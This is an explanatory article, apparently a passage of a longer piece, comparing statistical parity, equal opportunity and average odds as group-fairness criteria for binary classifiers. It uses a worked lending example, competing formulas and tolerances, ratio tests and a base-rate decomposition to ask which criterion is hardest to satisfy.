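# Which group-fairness criterion is hardest to satisfy: statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds compared

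## The three criteria and what it means for one to be harder

Group fairness criteria are statistical tests of whether an automated decision system treats different groups of people alike. These systems make or support yes/no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, interview an applicant or release a defendant. A program that sorts people into two classes like this is a binary classifier. Developers usually build one by machine learning, which means fitting the program to past cases whose outcomes they already know. Those cases reflect how people were treated in the past, so a classifier can end up favouring one group even when nobody meant it to. Deleting the column for race or sex does not reliably prevent this, because other columns can stand in for it. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, give the postcode as an example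 of a stand-in for race. Researchers therefore compare the system's decisions across groups.

The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that divides people into the groups being compared. The favourable outcome is the prediction a person would want. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), a paper on IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, gives receiving a loan, being hired and not being arrested as examples. By convention, the favourable outcome is the "positive" class, so a positive prediction is good for the person.

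### From counts to rates

Suppose a lender's classifier assesses 1,000 applicants from Group A and 1,000 from Group B. Group A contains 300 qualified people (those who would repay), and the classifier selects 180 of them, along with 56 of the 700 unqualified. Group B contains 100 qualified people, and the classifier selects 50 of them, along with 18 of the 900 unqualified. The confusion matrix is a table that sorts applicants into four boxes by whether they are qualified and whether the classifier selects them.

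| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 180 | 50 |
| Qualified but refused (false negatives) | 120 | 50 |
| Unqualified but selected (false positives) | 56 | 18 |
| Unqualified and refused (true negatives) | 644 | 882 |

These counts give four rates. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is favourable, here 0.30 in Group A and 0.10 in Group B. It doesn't depend on the classifier. The selection rate is the share of the group that the classifier selects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the group's qualified members that it selects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the unqualified members that it selects. These last three rates have different denominators, and most of the disagreement between fairness criteria comes from that difference.

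### The criteria and where they came from

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence, requires equal selection rates in the two groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, the usual reference, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) described it as meaning that the people receiving any given classification have the same demographics as the whole population. They did so largely to argue that it is not enough, since a classifier can match the group totals and still treat individuals in blatantly unfair ways.

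Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could satisfy statistical parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. They also object that statistical parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In the example, a classifier that selected exactly the qualified people would have selection rates of 0.30 and 0.10, a gap of 0.20, which is larger than the gap for the error-prone classifier in the table.

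Hardt and colleagues proposed two replacements in the same paper. Equalized odds requires both the TPR and the FPR to be equal across groups, so that people with the same true label have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs, so it applies only to qualified people. A perfect classifier satisfies both, because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group.

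Statistical parity can be checked without the true labels, an advantage over equal opportunity and equalized odds, which both assume the recorded labels are correct. *Machine learning fairness notions*, a 2020 survey, recommends statistical parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the labels untrustworthy.

Average odds came later, for people who compare many classifiers and want a single figure instead of the two gaps in equalized odds. Bellamy and colleagues define the average odds difference as the mean of the FPR difference and the TPR difference. In some versions of the formula, opposite gaps can cancel. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute version (AOD), which averages the sizes of the two gaps. Because the gaps can't cancel, AOD is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

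The other two criteria are each measured by a single number. The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap in selection rates, and the equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the gap in TPRs. Some writers use EOD for equalized odds instead, which causes confusion. For the lender, the calculations are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (180 + 56) / 1,000 = 0.236 | (50 + 18) / 1,000 = 0.068 | SPD = 0.168 |
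| TPR | 180 / 300 = 0.60 | 50 / 100 = 0.50 | EOD = 0.10 |
| FPR | 56 / 700 = 0.08 | 18 / 900 = 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Mean of the TPR and FPR gaps | | | AOD = (0.10 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.08 |

### Why people expect average odds to be hardest

People commonly expect average odds to be the hardest of the three criteria to satisfy because it requires a classifier to get two error rates right instead of one.

The published support for this concerns equalized odds, the requirement that average odds summarises. The documentation of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn says in *Common fairness metrics* that equalized odds is "stricter than demographic parity" because the groups must also have the same true and false positive rates. It adds that demographic parity can be the easiest of its metrics to implement. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) also presents equalized odds as stricter than equal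 opportunity, because both types of error must match.

Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity. As *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, any classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, but the reverse does not hold. The claim that equalized odds is stricter than statistical parity is much weaker, because satisfying the first does not guarantee the second. The perfect lender above satisfies equalized odds completely but misses statistical parity by 0.20. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, both can hold only if the TPR equals the FPR, which means qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones.

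Equalized odds sets two conditions, and a classifier that fails either one fails the test. AOD is the mean of two gaps, so it can be smaller than one of them. In the example, the FPR gap of 0.06 brings AOD down to 0.08, below the EOD of 0.10. The "two conditions" argument therefore applies fully to average odds only when AOD is exactly zero, since that requires EOD to be zero too, and real classifiers hardly ever reach exactly zero.

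### Four meanings of "hard"

Any of these criteria is easy to satisfy if nothing else matters. Hardt and colleagues note that a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds, and it also satisfies the other two criteria. If the lender refuses all 2,000 applicants, every gap drops to zero. The lender would still be right about 1,600 of them, an accuracy of 80%, compared with 87.8% for the classifier in the table.

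A criterion can be "hard" to satisfy in at least four senses. The gap may be large before anyone corrects the classifier, closing it may greatly reduce accuracy, mitigation methods (changes to the data, the training or the predictions that aim to shrink the gap) may often fail, or measuring the gap reliably may take more data. In the evidence that follows, statistical parity looks hardest by starting gap and by loss of accuracy, average odds looks hardest by a narrow margin for mitigation methods, and equal opportunity needs the most data.

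The lender's starting gaps are 0.168 for SPD, 0.10 for EOD and 0.08 for AOD, so average odds, supposedly the hardest criterion to satisfy, has the smallest gap. The sizes differ partly because a selection rate combines the TPR and the FPR in proportions set by the base rate, as *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) explains. The lender is an invented example, so it isn't evidence about real data, and other counts would give a different order.

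The size of a fairness gap does not determine how much accuracy is lost by closing it. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) enforced statistical parity and equal opportunity on six datasets and recorded the average loss of accuracy. The loss under statistical parity was at least as large on every dataset. The largest difference was between 2.6 percentage points for statistical parity and 0.5 for equal opportunity, while on one dataset neither criterion measurably reduced accuracy. That comparison leaves out equalized odds, but *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reaches a similar view of the wider literature, that equalizing selection rates tends to reduce accuracy while equalizing error rates often reduces it little or not at all. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* is less optimistic, warning that strong adherence to fairness criteria greatly reduces accuracy in most non-trivial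 applications, and it does not exempt the error-rate criteria.

The expectation is better supported when "harder" means more resistant to mitigation. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods and counted how often each measure fell by a statistically significant amount. Statistical parity difference fell in 59% of applications, equal opportunity difference in 52% and average odds difference in 50%. Average odds was therefore the most resistant of the three, but only two percentage points separated it from equal opportunity. All three figures are low for methods designed to reduce these gaps.

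With limited data, the denominators also determine how far a single decision moves each metric. If the lender reverses its decision on one qualified person in Group B, that group's TPR changes by 0.01, because it has only 100 qualified people, while its selection rate changes by 0.001. EOD therefore shifts ten times as far as SPD, and AOD, which halves the TPR gap, shifts five times as far. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside in their analysis on the condition that groups and labels are reasonably well balanced, but Group B is not balanced in this way. Fairlearn's guidance on both equalized odds and equal opportunity includes a similar warning that a large imbalance between the positive and negative classes worsens the statistical problems of small groups.

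### Three datasets

Invented applicants can show how the formulas behave, but ranking the criteria by how hard they are to satisfy in practice requires real data. Research on this question often uses the same three public datasets.

- **Adult** holds 48,842 records from the United States in 1994, and the favourable label is an income above $50,000 a year, which about a quarter of the people have.
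- **COMPAS**, which takes its name from a risk-scoring tool in use in US courts, holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016. The favourable label is no rearrest within two years, which applies to roughly 55% of the 6,172 defendants left after the usual cleaning.
- **The credit-default dataset** covers 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan in 2005, and the favourable label is no default on the next month's payment, which applies to about 78% of them.

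Li and colleagues use these favourable labels, with sex and race as the protected attributes for Adult and COMPAS, and sex and age for the credit data. Le Quy and colleagues code two of the three datasets the opposite way, making rearrest and default the positive class, as one might when the aim is to detect bad risks. The "true positives" are then the people whom the classifier correctly flags as bad risks, so EOD measures the gap among the unqualified. Recoding the lender's applicants this way lowers EOD from 0.10 to 0.06 and leaves SPD at 0.168 and AOD at 0.08. Average odds therefore goes from the smallest of the three gaps to the middle one, although the classifier's decisions are the same.

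## Fixing the formula and the tolerance

The lender's average odds figure of 0.08 comes from one formula. Software libraries also use the name "average odds difference" for other formulas, and some papers instead report the equalized odds difference, which is a different quantity. On the same 2,000 applicants, these formulas give values from 0.02 to 0.10. Determining whether average odds is harder to satisfy than equal opportunity therefore requires choosing a formula first, and then a tolerance, which is the largest gap that still counts as satisfying the criterion.

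### Four formulas for the same two gaps

All the formulas start from two numbers, the TPR gap t and the FPR gap f, each calculated as Group A's rate minus Group B's. For the lender, t = 0.10 and f = 0.06.

IBM's toolkit AIF360 uses the signed mean, which adds the two gaps with their signs and halves the sum. It subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's, so the lender's result is −0.08 when Group A is the privileged group, or 0.08 in absolute value. *FairBalance* (2021) and *FairRF* (2026), two papers on methods for reducing bias, give the same formula.

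The **absolute mean** drops the signs of the two gaps before averaging them. Li and colleagues use this version and cite several earlier software-engineering studies for the practice. The lender's figure is again 0.08, because both gaps favour Group A and so don't cancel. AIF360 also offers this version, but calls it "average odds error". Dropping the sign after averaging is different, because gaps in opposite directions have already cancelled. Descriptions in words often don't specify which version is meant. For example, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes AOD as the average of the differences in FPR and TPR, which fits both.

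**The mean with one sign reversed.** The documentation of Jurity, an open-source library from the financial company Fidelity, subtracts the groups' FPRs in one order and their TPRs in the other. The formula in its *About Algorithmic Fairness* page gives the lender (0.06 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.02. This equals Group B's balanced accuracy (0.74) minus Group A's (0.76), where balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate (the share of unqualified people whom the classifier refuses). Fairo's *Average Odds Difference* gives the same quantity by averaging the gaps in true positive and true negative rates.

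The Fairlearn toolkit's equalized odds difference function returns the larger of the two gaps, here 0.10. Users can choose the mean of the absolute gaps instead. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses clearer names, calling the larger gap the "equalized odds gap" and the average the "mean equalized odds gap".

### When the gaps cancel

The signed and absolute means agree for the lender only because both of its gaps have the same sign. Suppose the classifier treats Group A as before and still selects 50 of Group B's 100 qualified applicants, but now selects 162 of Group B's 900 unqualified applicants instead of 18. Group B's FPR rises to 0.18, so the FPR gap becomes −0.10, while the TPR gap stays at +0.10.

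The signed mean is then exactly zero, but equalized odds fails because qualified people are selected less often in Group B than in Group A, and unqualified people more often. The statistical parity gap is also small, at 0.024 (selection rates of 0.236 and 0.212). The classifier is worse at telling qualified from unqualified people in Group B, but its two kinds of mistake offset each other in the totals.

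*Fairness Metrics* illustrates a failure of equalized odds with an orange group and a blue group, whose TPRs are 0.7 and 0.4 and whose FPRs are 0.2 and 0.4. The TPR gap of +0.3 and the FPR gap of −0.2 partly cancel, so the signed mean is 0.05, which would usually pass as fair.

| | Lender | Lender with cancelling gaps | Orange and blue groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, FPR gap | +0.10, +0.06 | +0.10, −0.10 | +0.30, −0.20 |
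| Signed mean, in size | 0.08 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Absolute mean | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Mean with one sign reversed, in size | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Larger gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The reversed formula fails in the opposite case. It equals zero when the two gaps have the same size and direction, as they would if the classifier favored everyone in Group A by the same amount.

The signed mean is zero whenever equalized odds holds, because both gaps are zero, but it can also be zero when equalized odds doesn't hold, as in the middle column of the table. The statement in AIF360's documentation for the signed mean that "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds" is therefore true in one direction only. The documentation makes the same statement about the average odds error, where it is correct.

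The mistake has spread to IBM's *Average odds difference* (2023), a page for users of its monitoring software, which also treats zero as equal odds. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* describes zero as perfect fairness under equalized odds, then warns further down the page that the two gaps can offset each other. *FairBalance* correctly requires both the signed mean and the TPR gap to be zero, which means the FPR gap must be zero as well.

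Cancellation also makes the sign hard to interpret. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*, which documents another signed version, includes a worked example with ten people. The classifier is right about all four members of group a. In group b, it misses one of the three people whose true label is positive and wrongly selects all three whose true label is negative. The TPR gap is +0.33 and the FPR gap is −1, so the function returns −0.33, which means bias against group a according to the page's guide. That makes some sense if a wrongly granted loan counts as a benefit, but it is an odd summary of a classifier that made no mistakes about group a. The mean of the absolute gaps would be 0.67.

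When a contributor proposed adding average odds to Fairlearn, one of its developers pointed out in the discussion, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, that gaps of opposite sign can cancel in AIF360's formula. Another was very surprised, since the two rates are looked at separately to stop one from hiding the other. They chose to average the absolute gaps instead. One participant would still rather see people report the two error rates separately, which seems reasonable, since anyone who has both gaps can work out every figure in the table.

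### Which measure can exceed which

The measures always fall in the same order:

signed mean (in size) ≤ absolute mean ≤ larger gap

In symbols, |t + f| / 2 ≤ (|t| + |f|) / 2 ≤ max(|t|, |f|). The first inequality holds because gaps with opposite signs offset each other when added. The signed and absolute means are therefore equal when the gaps have the same sign or one of them is zero. The second inequality holds because the average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. The absolute mean equals the larger gap only when the two gaps are the same size.

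The comparison with equal opportunity takes one more line. EOD is |t|, so AOD is larger than EOD exactly when

(|t| + |f|) / 2 > |t|, that is, when |f| > |t|.

So average odds shows a larger gap than equal opportunity if and only if the classifier treats the two groups more differently among unqualified people than among qualified people. Average odds minus equal opportunity is half the amount by which the gap among unqualified people exceeds the gap among qualified people. For the lender, this is (0.06 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.02.

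Strict equalized odds, by contrast, keeps equal opportunity's limit on the TPR gap and adds a limit on the FPR gap, which *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* calls "predictive equality". At the same tolerance, it can therefore never be easier to satisfy than equal opportunity.

A classifier can satisfy average odds but fail equal opportunity at the same tolerance. If its TPR gap is 0.15 and its FPR gap is 0.03, its average odds difference (AOD) is 0.09, so it passes average odds at a tolerance of 0.1 but fails equal opportunity. If the two gaps are swapped, it passes both, because its TPR gap is 0.03 and its AOD is still 0.09.

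An AOD of 0.1 allows one gap to be as large as 0.2 if the other is zero. To be sure from AOD alone that neither gap exceeds 0.1, a tester would have to lower the tolerance to 0.05, which would also reject many classifiers whose gaps are both acceptable. The signed mean can't provide this assurance at any tolerance, because two large gaps in opposite directions can average to zero.

### Three meanings of "EOD"

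A reader who wants to compare published figures has a further problem, because the abbreviation EOD stands for three different quantities.

- **The TPR gap.** Here EOD is short for equal opportunity difference. Li and colleagues use it this way, as does *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026).
- **The larger of the TPR and FPR gaps.** Here it is short for equalized odds difference. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, both use this definition.
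- **The mean of the absolute gaps.** Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, write EOD for what other papers call AOD.

For the lender, these are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08, close enough that the confusion can go unnoticed. If refusal counts as the positive class, they become 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08, so "EOD" is above or below average odds depending on which meaning is used.

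A metric's formula is a safer guide to what it measures than its full name. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which presents a large collection of fairness datasets, writes out "Equalized Odds Difference (EOD)", but its formula contains only true positive rates. If every term is conditional on a positive true label (usually written Y = 1), the quantity is the TPR gap. If some terms are conditional on Y = 0, the metric includes FPRs, and its definition also depends on whether the formula takes a maximum or a mean.

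If a paper gives no formula for EOD, its other abbreviations can help identify it. When a paper reports SPD, AOD and EOD together, EOD almost certainly refers to equal opportunity, since AOD already covers equalized odds. If equal opportunity has its own abbreviation, such as EOP in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* or EO in Recasens and colleagues, EOD must be something else. EOD also can't be the larger of the true-positive and false-positive rate gaps if it is smaller than the absolute AOD in any row of a results table.

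The sign convention needs the same care. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) defines EOD as the difference in TPR between the unprivileged and privileged groups, but interprets a negative value as a higher TPR for the unprivileged group. Subtracting in that order gives a negative value when the unprivileged group's TPR is lower.

### How large a gap is acceptable

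Exact fairness is sometimes impossible, as *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) notes, so testers allow some gap between groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats any gap from zero up to the tolerance as acceptable and tests whether the true gap exceeds it.

The most common tolerance is 0.1. Holistic AI's documentation gives −0.1 to 0.1 as the acceptable range for the signed mean, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a difference in selection rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. The paper calls this threshold a research convention that is not legally binding in any of the eight areas it studies. Neither source derives the number from the harm a gap of that size would cause.

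At a tolerance of 0.1, the lender fails statistical parity (0.168) and passes average odds (0.08). Its EOD is exactly 0.10, which passes if the gap may equal the tolerance and fails if it must be smaller. If one more qualified applicant in Group B were selected, the result would be the same under either rule.

A fixed tolerance is also much less strict for rare events than for common ones. The lender selects only 8% of Group A's unqualified applicants. If it selected none of Group B's, the FPR gap would be 0.08, which would still pass. When rates are this low, a 0.1 tolerance hardly constrains the FPR, which also makes average odds easier to satisfy.

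### Ratios change the ranking

The main alternative is to divide one group's rate by the other's. The four-fifths rule, from US guidelines on employee selection, checks whether each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* calls it the dominant US legal test for adverse impact. But the rule applies to employment. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* notes that the US law on lending discrimination does not adopt it, and the paper uses 0.8 for loans only as a rule of thumb.

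Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two approaches relate. Put the smaller rate over the larger one. The amount by which this ratio falls short of 1 equals the difference divided by the larger rate:

1 − ratio = difference / larger rate

No rate is above 1, so the shortfall is always at least as big as the difference. In their example, two groups have false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, but one group suffers the error twice as often as the other.

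The same equation shows when the four-fifths rule is stricter than a 0.1 tolerance. A ratio of at least 0.8 allows a difference of up to a fifth of the larger rate, so the rule is stricter when the larger rate is below 0.5 and looser when it is above 0.5. The lender's three rates fall on both sides of 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio | Largest difference that four-fifths allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
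| Selection rate | 0.236 | 0.068 | 0.168 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| FPR | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.016 |

The FPR gap is the smallest of the three when measured as a difference but the worst when measured as a ratio. With ratios, equal opportunity now passes, while statistical parity and the FPR condition both fail badly. Fairlearn's equalized odds ratio is the smaller of the TPR and FPR ratios, here 0.25, which makes equalized odds the hardest criterion for this lender, narrowly ahead of statistical parity. Fairlearn can also average the two ratios, which gives 0.54. That still fails, but it makes statistical parity the hardest criterion again.

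Real data show part of this pattern. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) trained three kinds of model on five credit and income datasets and accepted ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 (the upper limit is the four-fifths rule with the groups swapped). Before any correction, the selection ratio fell outside that band in 9 of the 15 combinations and the TPR ratio in only 3. The contrast was sharpest for logistic regression on the Adult income data, which had a selection ratio of 0.32 and a TPR ratio of 0.925. They did not include FPR ratios, so their results compare statistical parity with equal opportunity but not with average odds.

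Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. All five research teams they asked about using differences said they had followed earlier work. Yeh and colleagues also generated 1.5 million logistic regression models with random settings for each of several test conditions, on COMPAS and on a dataset of political statements labelled true or false. When the models had no access to the protected attribute, the differences in error rates stayed small but the ratios ranged from perfectly equal to completely unequal, so a small difference was weak evidence of fairness.

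One reason for caution about that advice is that ratios become unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) warns in a study of face verification. If the lender selected 9 unqualified people from Group B instead of 18, the FPR difference would rise only from 0.06 to 0.07, but the ratio would halve from 0.25 to 0.125.

The other reason is that a ratio depends on which outcome one counts. The lender's selection rates have a ratio of 0.29, but its refusal rates for the same decisions, 0.764 and 0.932, have a ratio of 0.82, which passes. Likewise, the FPR ratio of 0.25 becomes 0.94 if one compares the shares of unqualified people whom the lender correctly refuses. The size of a difference is the same either way. The employment rule avoids the ambiguity because it specifies selection rates, but researchers now apply its 0.8 threshold to other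 quantities. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), for instance, extends it "by analogy" to measures of how well a hiring system ranks candidates. A four-fifths result for error rates therefore means little unless the tester states which rate was used.

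## Working out which gap should be largest

The lender's SPD of 0.168 is larger than both of its error-rate gaps, 0.10 for the TPR and 0.06 for the FPR. Each group's selection rate is an average of its TPR and FPR, weighted by its base rate, so the extra comes from the difference in base rates between the groups. A little algebra shows how much this difference adds, and lets a tester predict the ranking of the three criteria fairly well before measuring anything.

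### Splitting the selection-rate gap

Everyone whom the lender selects is either qualified or unqualified, so for each group

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The selection rate for Group A is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.180 + 0.056 = 0.236. For Group B it is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.050 + 0.018 = 0.068. The difference is 0.168, of which 0.130 comes from qualified people and 0.038 from unqualified people.

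Each of those two numbers is a difference between two products, so it is exactly the sum of two terms. Each term is the mean of one factor times the gap in the other.

- Qualified: 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.020 + 0.110 = 0.130
- Unqualified: 0.80 × 0.06 + 0.05 × (−0.20) = 0.048 − 0.010 = 0.038

The minus sign appears because Group A, having a larger share of qualified people, has a smaller share of unqualified ones. Two of the four parts contain the base-rate gap of 0.20. Put together, they make 0.20 × (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.100, and the whole identity is

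selection-rate gap = mean base rate × TPR gap + (1 − mean base rate) × FPR gap + (mean TPR − mean FPR) × base-rate gap

0.168 = 0.020 + 0.048 + 0.100

Each gap is Group A minus Group B, with its sign kept, and SPD is the absolute value of the total. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* proves a version that uses one group's rates as weights instead of the means. With Group A's base rate, the lender's terms are 0.030, 0.042 and 0.096; with Group B's, they are 0.010, 0.054 and 0.104. The total is the same whichever weights are used, but the shares shift a little, so the third decimal place of any single term doesn't mean much.

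The formula for one group's selection rate can also be used to check published figures. *Fairness Metrics* prints FPRs of 0.2 for its orange group and 0.4 for its blue group, which would give the orange group a selection rate of 0.53, but the paper reports 0.6. In its table of counts, the model wrongly approves 8 of 20 orange defaulters and 4 of 20 blue ones, so the printed FPRs are swapped. With the correct FPRs, the TPR and FPR gaps are +0.3 and +0.2. These don't cancel, and their signed mean is 0.25 rather than the 0.05 that the printed rates would give.

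### What a better classifier does to statistical parity

The third term affects only statistical parity. Equal opportunity and average odds compare people with the same true label, so neither depends on how many such people each group contains. For the lender, this term accounts for about 60% of SPD.

Its size depends on the difference between the TPR and the FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index. The index measures how much more likely the classifier is to select a qualified person than an unqualified one. It is 0.50 for the lender, and raising it is the main aim of building a classifier. Suppose the lender improves its model until it selects 90% of the qualified people and 2% of the unqualified in both groups. Both error-rate gaps are now zero, so EOD and AOD are zero too. But the index has risen to 0.88, so SPD has risen to 0.20 × 0.88 = 0.176.

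del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, derive this product for any classifier with equal error rates. Because the index can't exceed 1, SPD in that situation can't exceed the base-rate gap, a limit that Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, also prove. A perfect classifier, whose index is exactly 1, reaches the limit, which is where its SPD of 0.20 on the lender's applicants comes from.

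The opposite extreme is a classifier that ignores its inputs. If it picks 30% of applicants by lottery, every applicant has the same chance, regardless of group or qualifications. The index and all three terms are then zero, so the classifier satisfies all three criteria even though it is useless for identifying qualified applicants.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* uses the example of a fictional bank that preselects mortgage applications. About 33% of experienced workers repay on time, compared with 10% of young workers. The paper compares three classifiers, and the three gaps can be calculated from its counts.

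| | Selects 30% of everyone | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, experienced and young | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| FPR, experienced and young | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.26 |
| SPD | 0 | 0.093 | 0 |
| EOD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AOD | 0 | 0 | 0.078 |

In the middle column, only the base-rate term is left, 0.233 × 0.40 = 0.093. In the last column, that term rises to 0.122 because the classifier is better at telling good applicants from bad, but the higher FPR for young workers contributes −0.122 and cancels it. Average odds is the only criterion this classifier fails to meet exactly. So the common expectation about average odds can hold even where base rates differ a lot, provided the errors favour the group with the lower base rate.

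### When the base rates are equal

When base rates are equal, the third term disappears and SPD is a weighted average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If the lender kept its error rates but both groups had a base rate of 0.20, SPD would drop from 0.168 to 0.068. EOD would still be 0.10 and AOD 0.08, so the statistical parity gap would go from the largest of the three to the smallest.

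The weights can shrink a gap considerably. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* points out that if the FPRs are also equal, SPD is the base rate times the TPR gap. At a base rate of 0.20, a TPR gap of 0.10 gives an SPD of only 0.02. TPR and FPR gaps with opposite signs can cancel completely. The same paper constructs a case in which half of each group is qualified and the classifier is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. It selects half of each group, so SPD is zero, while EOD and AOD are both 1, the largest possible value.

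Equal base rates therefore give the strongest support to the idea that equalized odds is harder to satisfy than statistical parity. In this case, the larger of the two error-rate gaps, which is Fairlearn's default measure of equalized odds, can never be below SPD. AOD can be, because it is the mean of the two gaps. For example, with a base rate of 0.20 in both groups, a TPR gap of 0.02 and an FPR gap of 0.10, AOD is 0.06 and SPD is 0.084.

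### How large a base-rate gap it takes

Suppose Group A has the higher base rate, the higher TPR and the higher FPR, as it does at the lender. All three terms then have the same sign and add up. Rearranging the identity shows that SPD is larger than EOD whenever

base-rate term > (1 − mean base rate) × (TPR gap − FPR gap)

The lender's base-rate term is 0.100, well above the right-hand side of 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032, so SPD is larger than the equal opportunity difference. With the same error rates and mean base rate, SPD would still be larger if the two base rates were much closer together, as long as they differed by more than 0.064 (for example, 0.235 in one group and 0.165 in the other). SPD exceeds AOD whenever the base-rate gap is above 0.024, because the factor of 0.80 is replaced by one half minus the mean base rate, which is 0.30.

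We can expect the signs to line up like this when a developer applies one cut-off to everybody's score and the scores are calibrated (a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being qualified). The group with the higher base rate then tends to have higher scores among both its qualified and unqualified members. Suppose everyone scores either 0.8 or 0.2, the cut-off is 0.5, and half of Group A but only a quarter of Group B has the higher score. The base rates are then 0.50 and 0.35, the TPRs 0.80 and 0.57, and the FPRs 0.20 and 0.08. The TPR, FPR and base-rate terms are 0.097, 0.071 and 0.082, which add up to an SPD of 0.25, larger than the EOD of 0.23 and the AOD of 0.18. Without the base-rate term, SPD would be only about 0.17, the smallest of the three.

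The terms aren't independent, though. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove that under certain conditions a base-rate gap alone creates a TPR gap in an ideal classifier that applies the same rule to both groups. If qualified people in Group B are scarce, the rule mostly reflects everyone else, and its boundary can cut through the region where those qualified people are found.

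To measure the effect, they compare this rule with one learned after adding qualified members of Group B until the base rates match. The additions can only raise an applicant's estimated odds of being qualified. With base rates of 0.30 and 0.10, the odds are multiplied by up to 3.9, the maximum occurring when all similar qualified applicants belong to Group B. An applicant with an estimated 21% chance could then just reach the 50% cut-off. The proof also requires Group B's qualified members to be over-represented just below the boundary, which is plausible but not certain in any given dataset.

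This indirect effect widens the equal opportunity gap more than the statistical parity gap. Widening the lender's TPR gap by 0.10 adds 0.10 to EOD and 0.05 to AOD, but only 0.02 to SPD, because the mean base rate is 0.20. A base-rate gap therefore raises SPD directly and EOD indirectly, and which rises more depends on how good the classifier is.

A firmer result holds for very accurate classifiers. The proof in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) relies on the fact that a group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by no more than the group's error rate, since each mistake adds or removes at most one selected person. SPD is therefore at least the base-rate gap minus the sum of the two groups' error rates. The lender's error rates, 0.176 and 0.068, add up to more than the base-rate gap of 0.20, so the bound doesn't constrain its SPD. If the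 lender were wrong about only 5% of each group, SPD would have to be at least 0.10.

Even that doesn't guarantee that SPD is the largest gap. Suppose all the mistakes in Group A are refusals of qualified people, and all the mistakes in Group B are approvals of unqualified people. With 5% errors in each group, the selection rates are 0.25 and 0.15, so SPD is 0.10. The TPRs are 0.83 and 1, so EOD is 0.17, and AOD is 0.11. SPD is the smallest of the three gaps, despite 95% accuracy and a base-rate gap of 0.20. This pattern would be unusual in an uncorrected classifier, but training for statistical parity leads to roughly this result, because it has to offset the base-rate term with errors that favour the group with the lower base rate.

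### Floors and ceilings

The gap between two groups' rates must be small when both rates are close to 0 or both are close to 1. When the favourable outcome is rare, an accurate classifier selects few people, including only a small fraction of the many who are unqualified, so both groups' FPRs are close to 0. The FPR gap can't be larger than the larger FPR, so it must also be small, but the TPR gap can still be wide.

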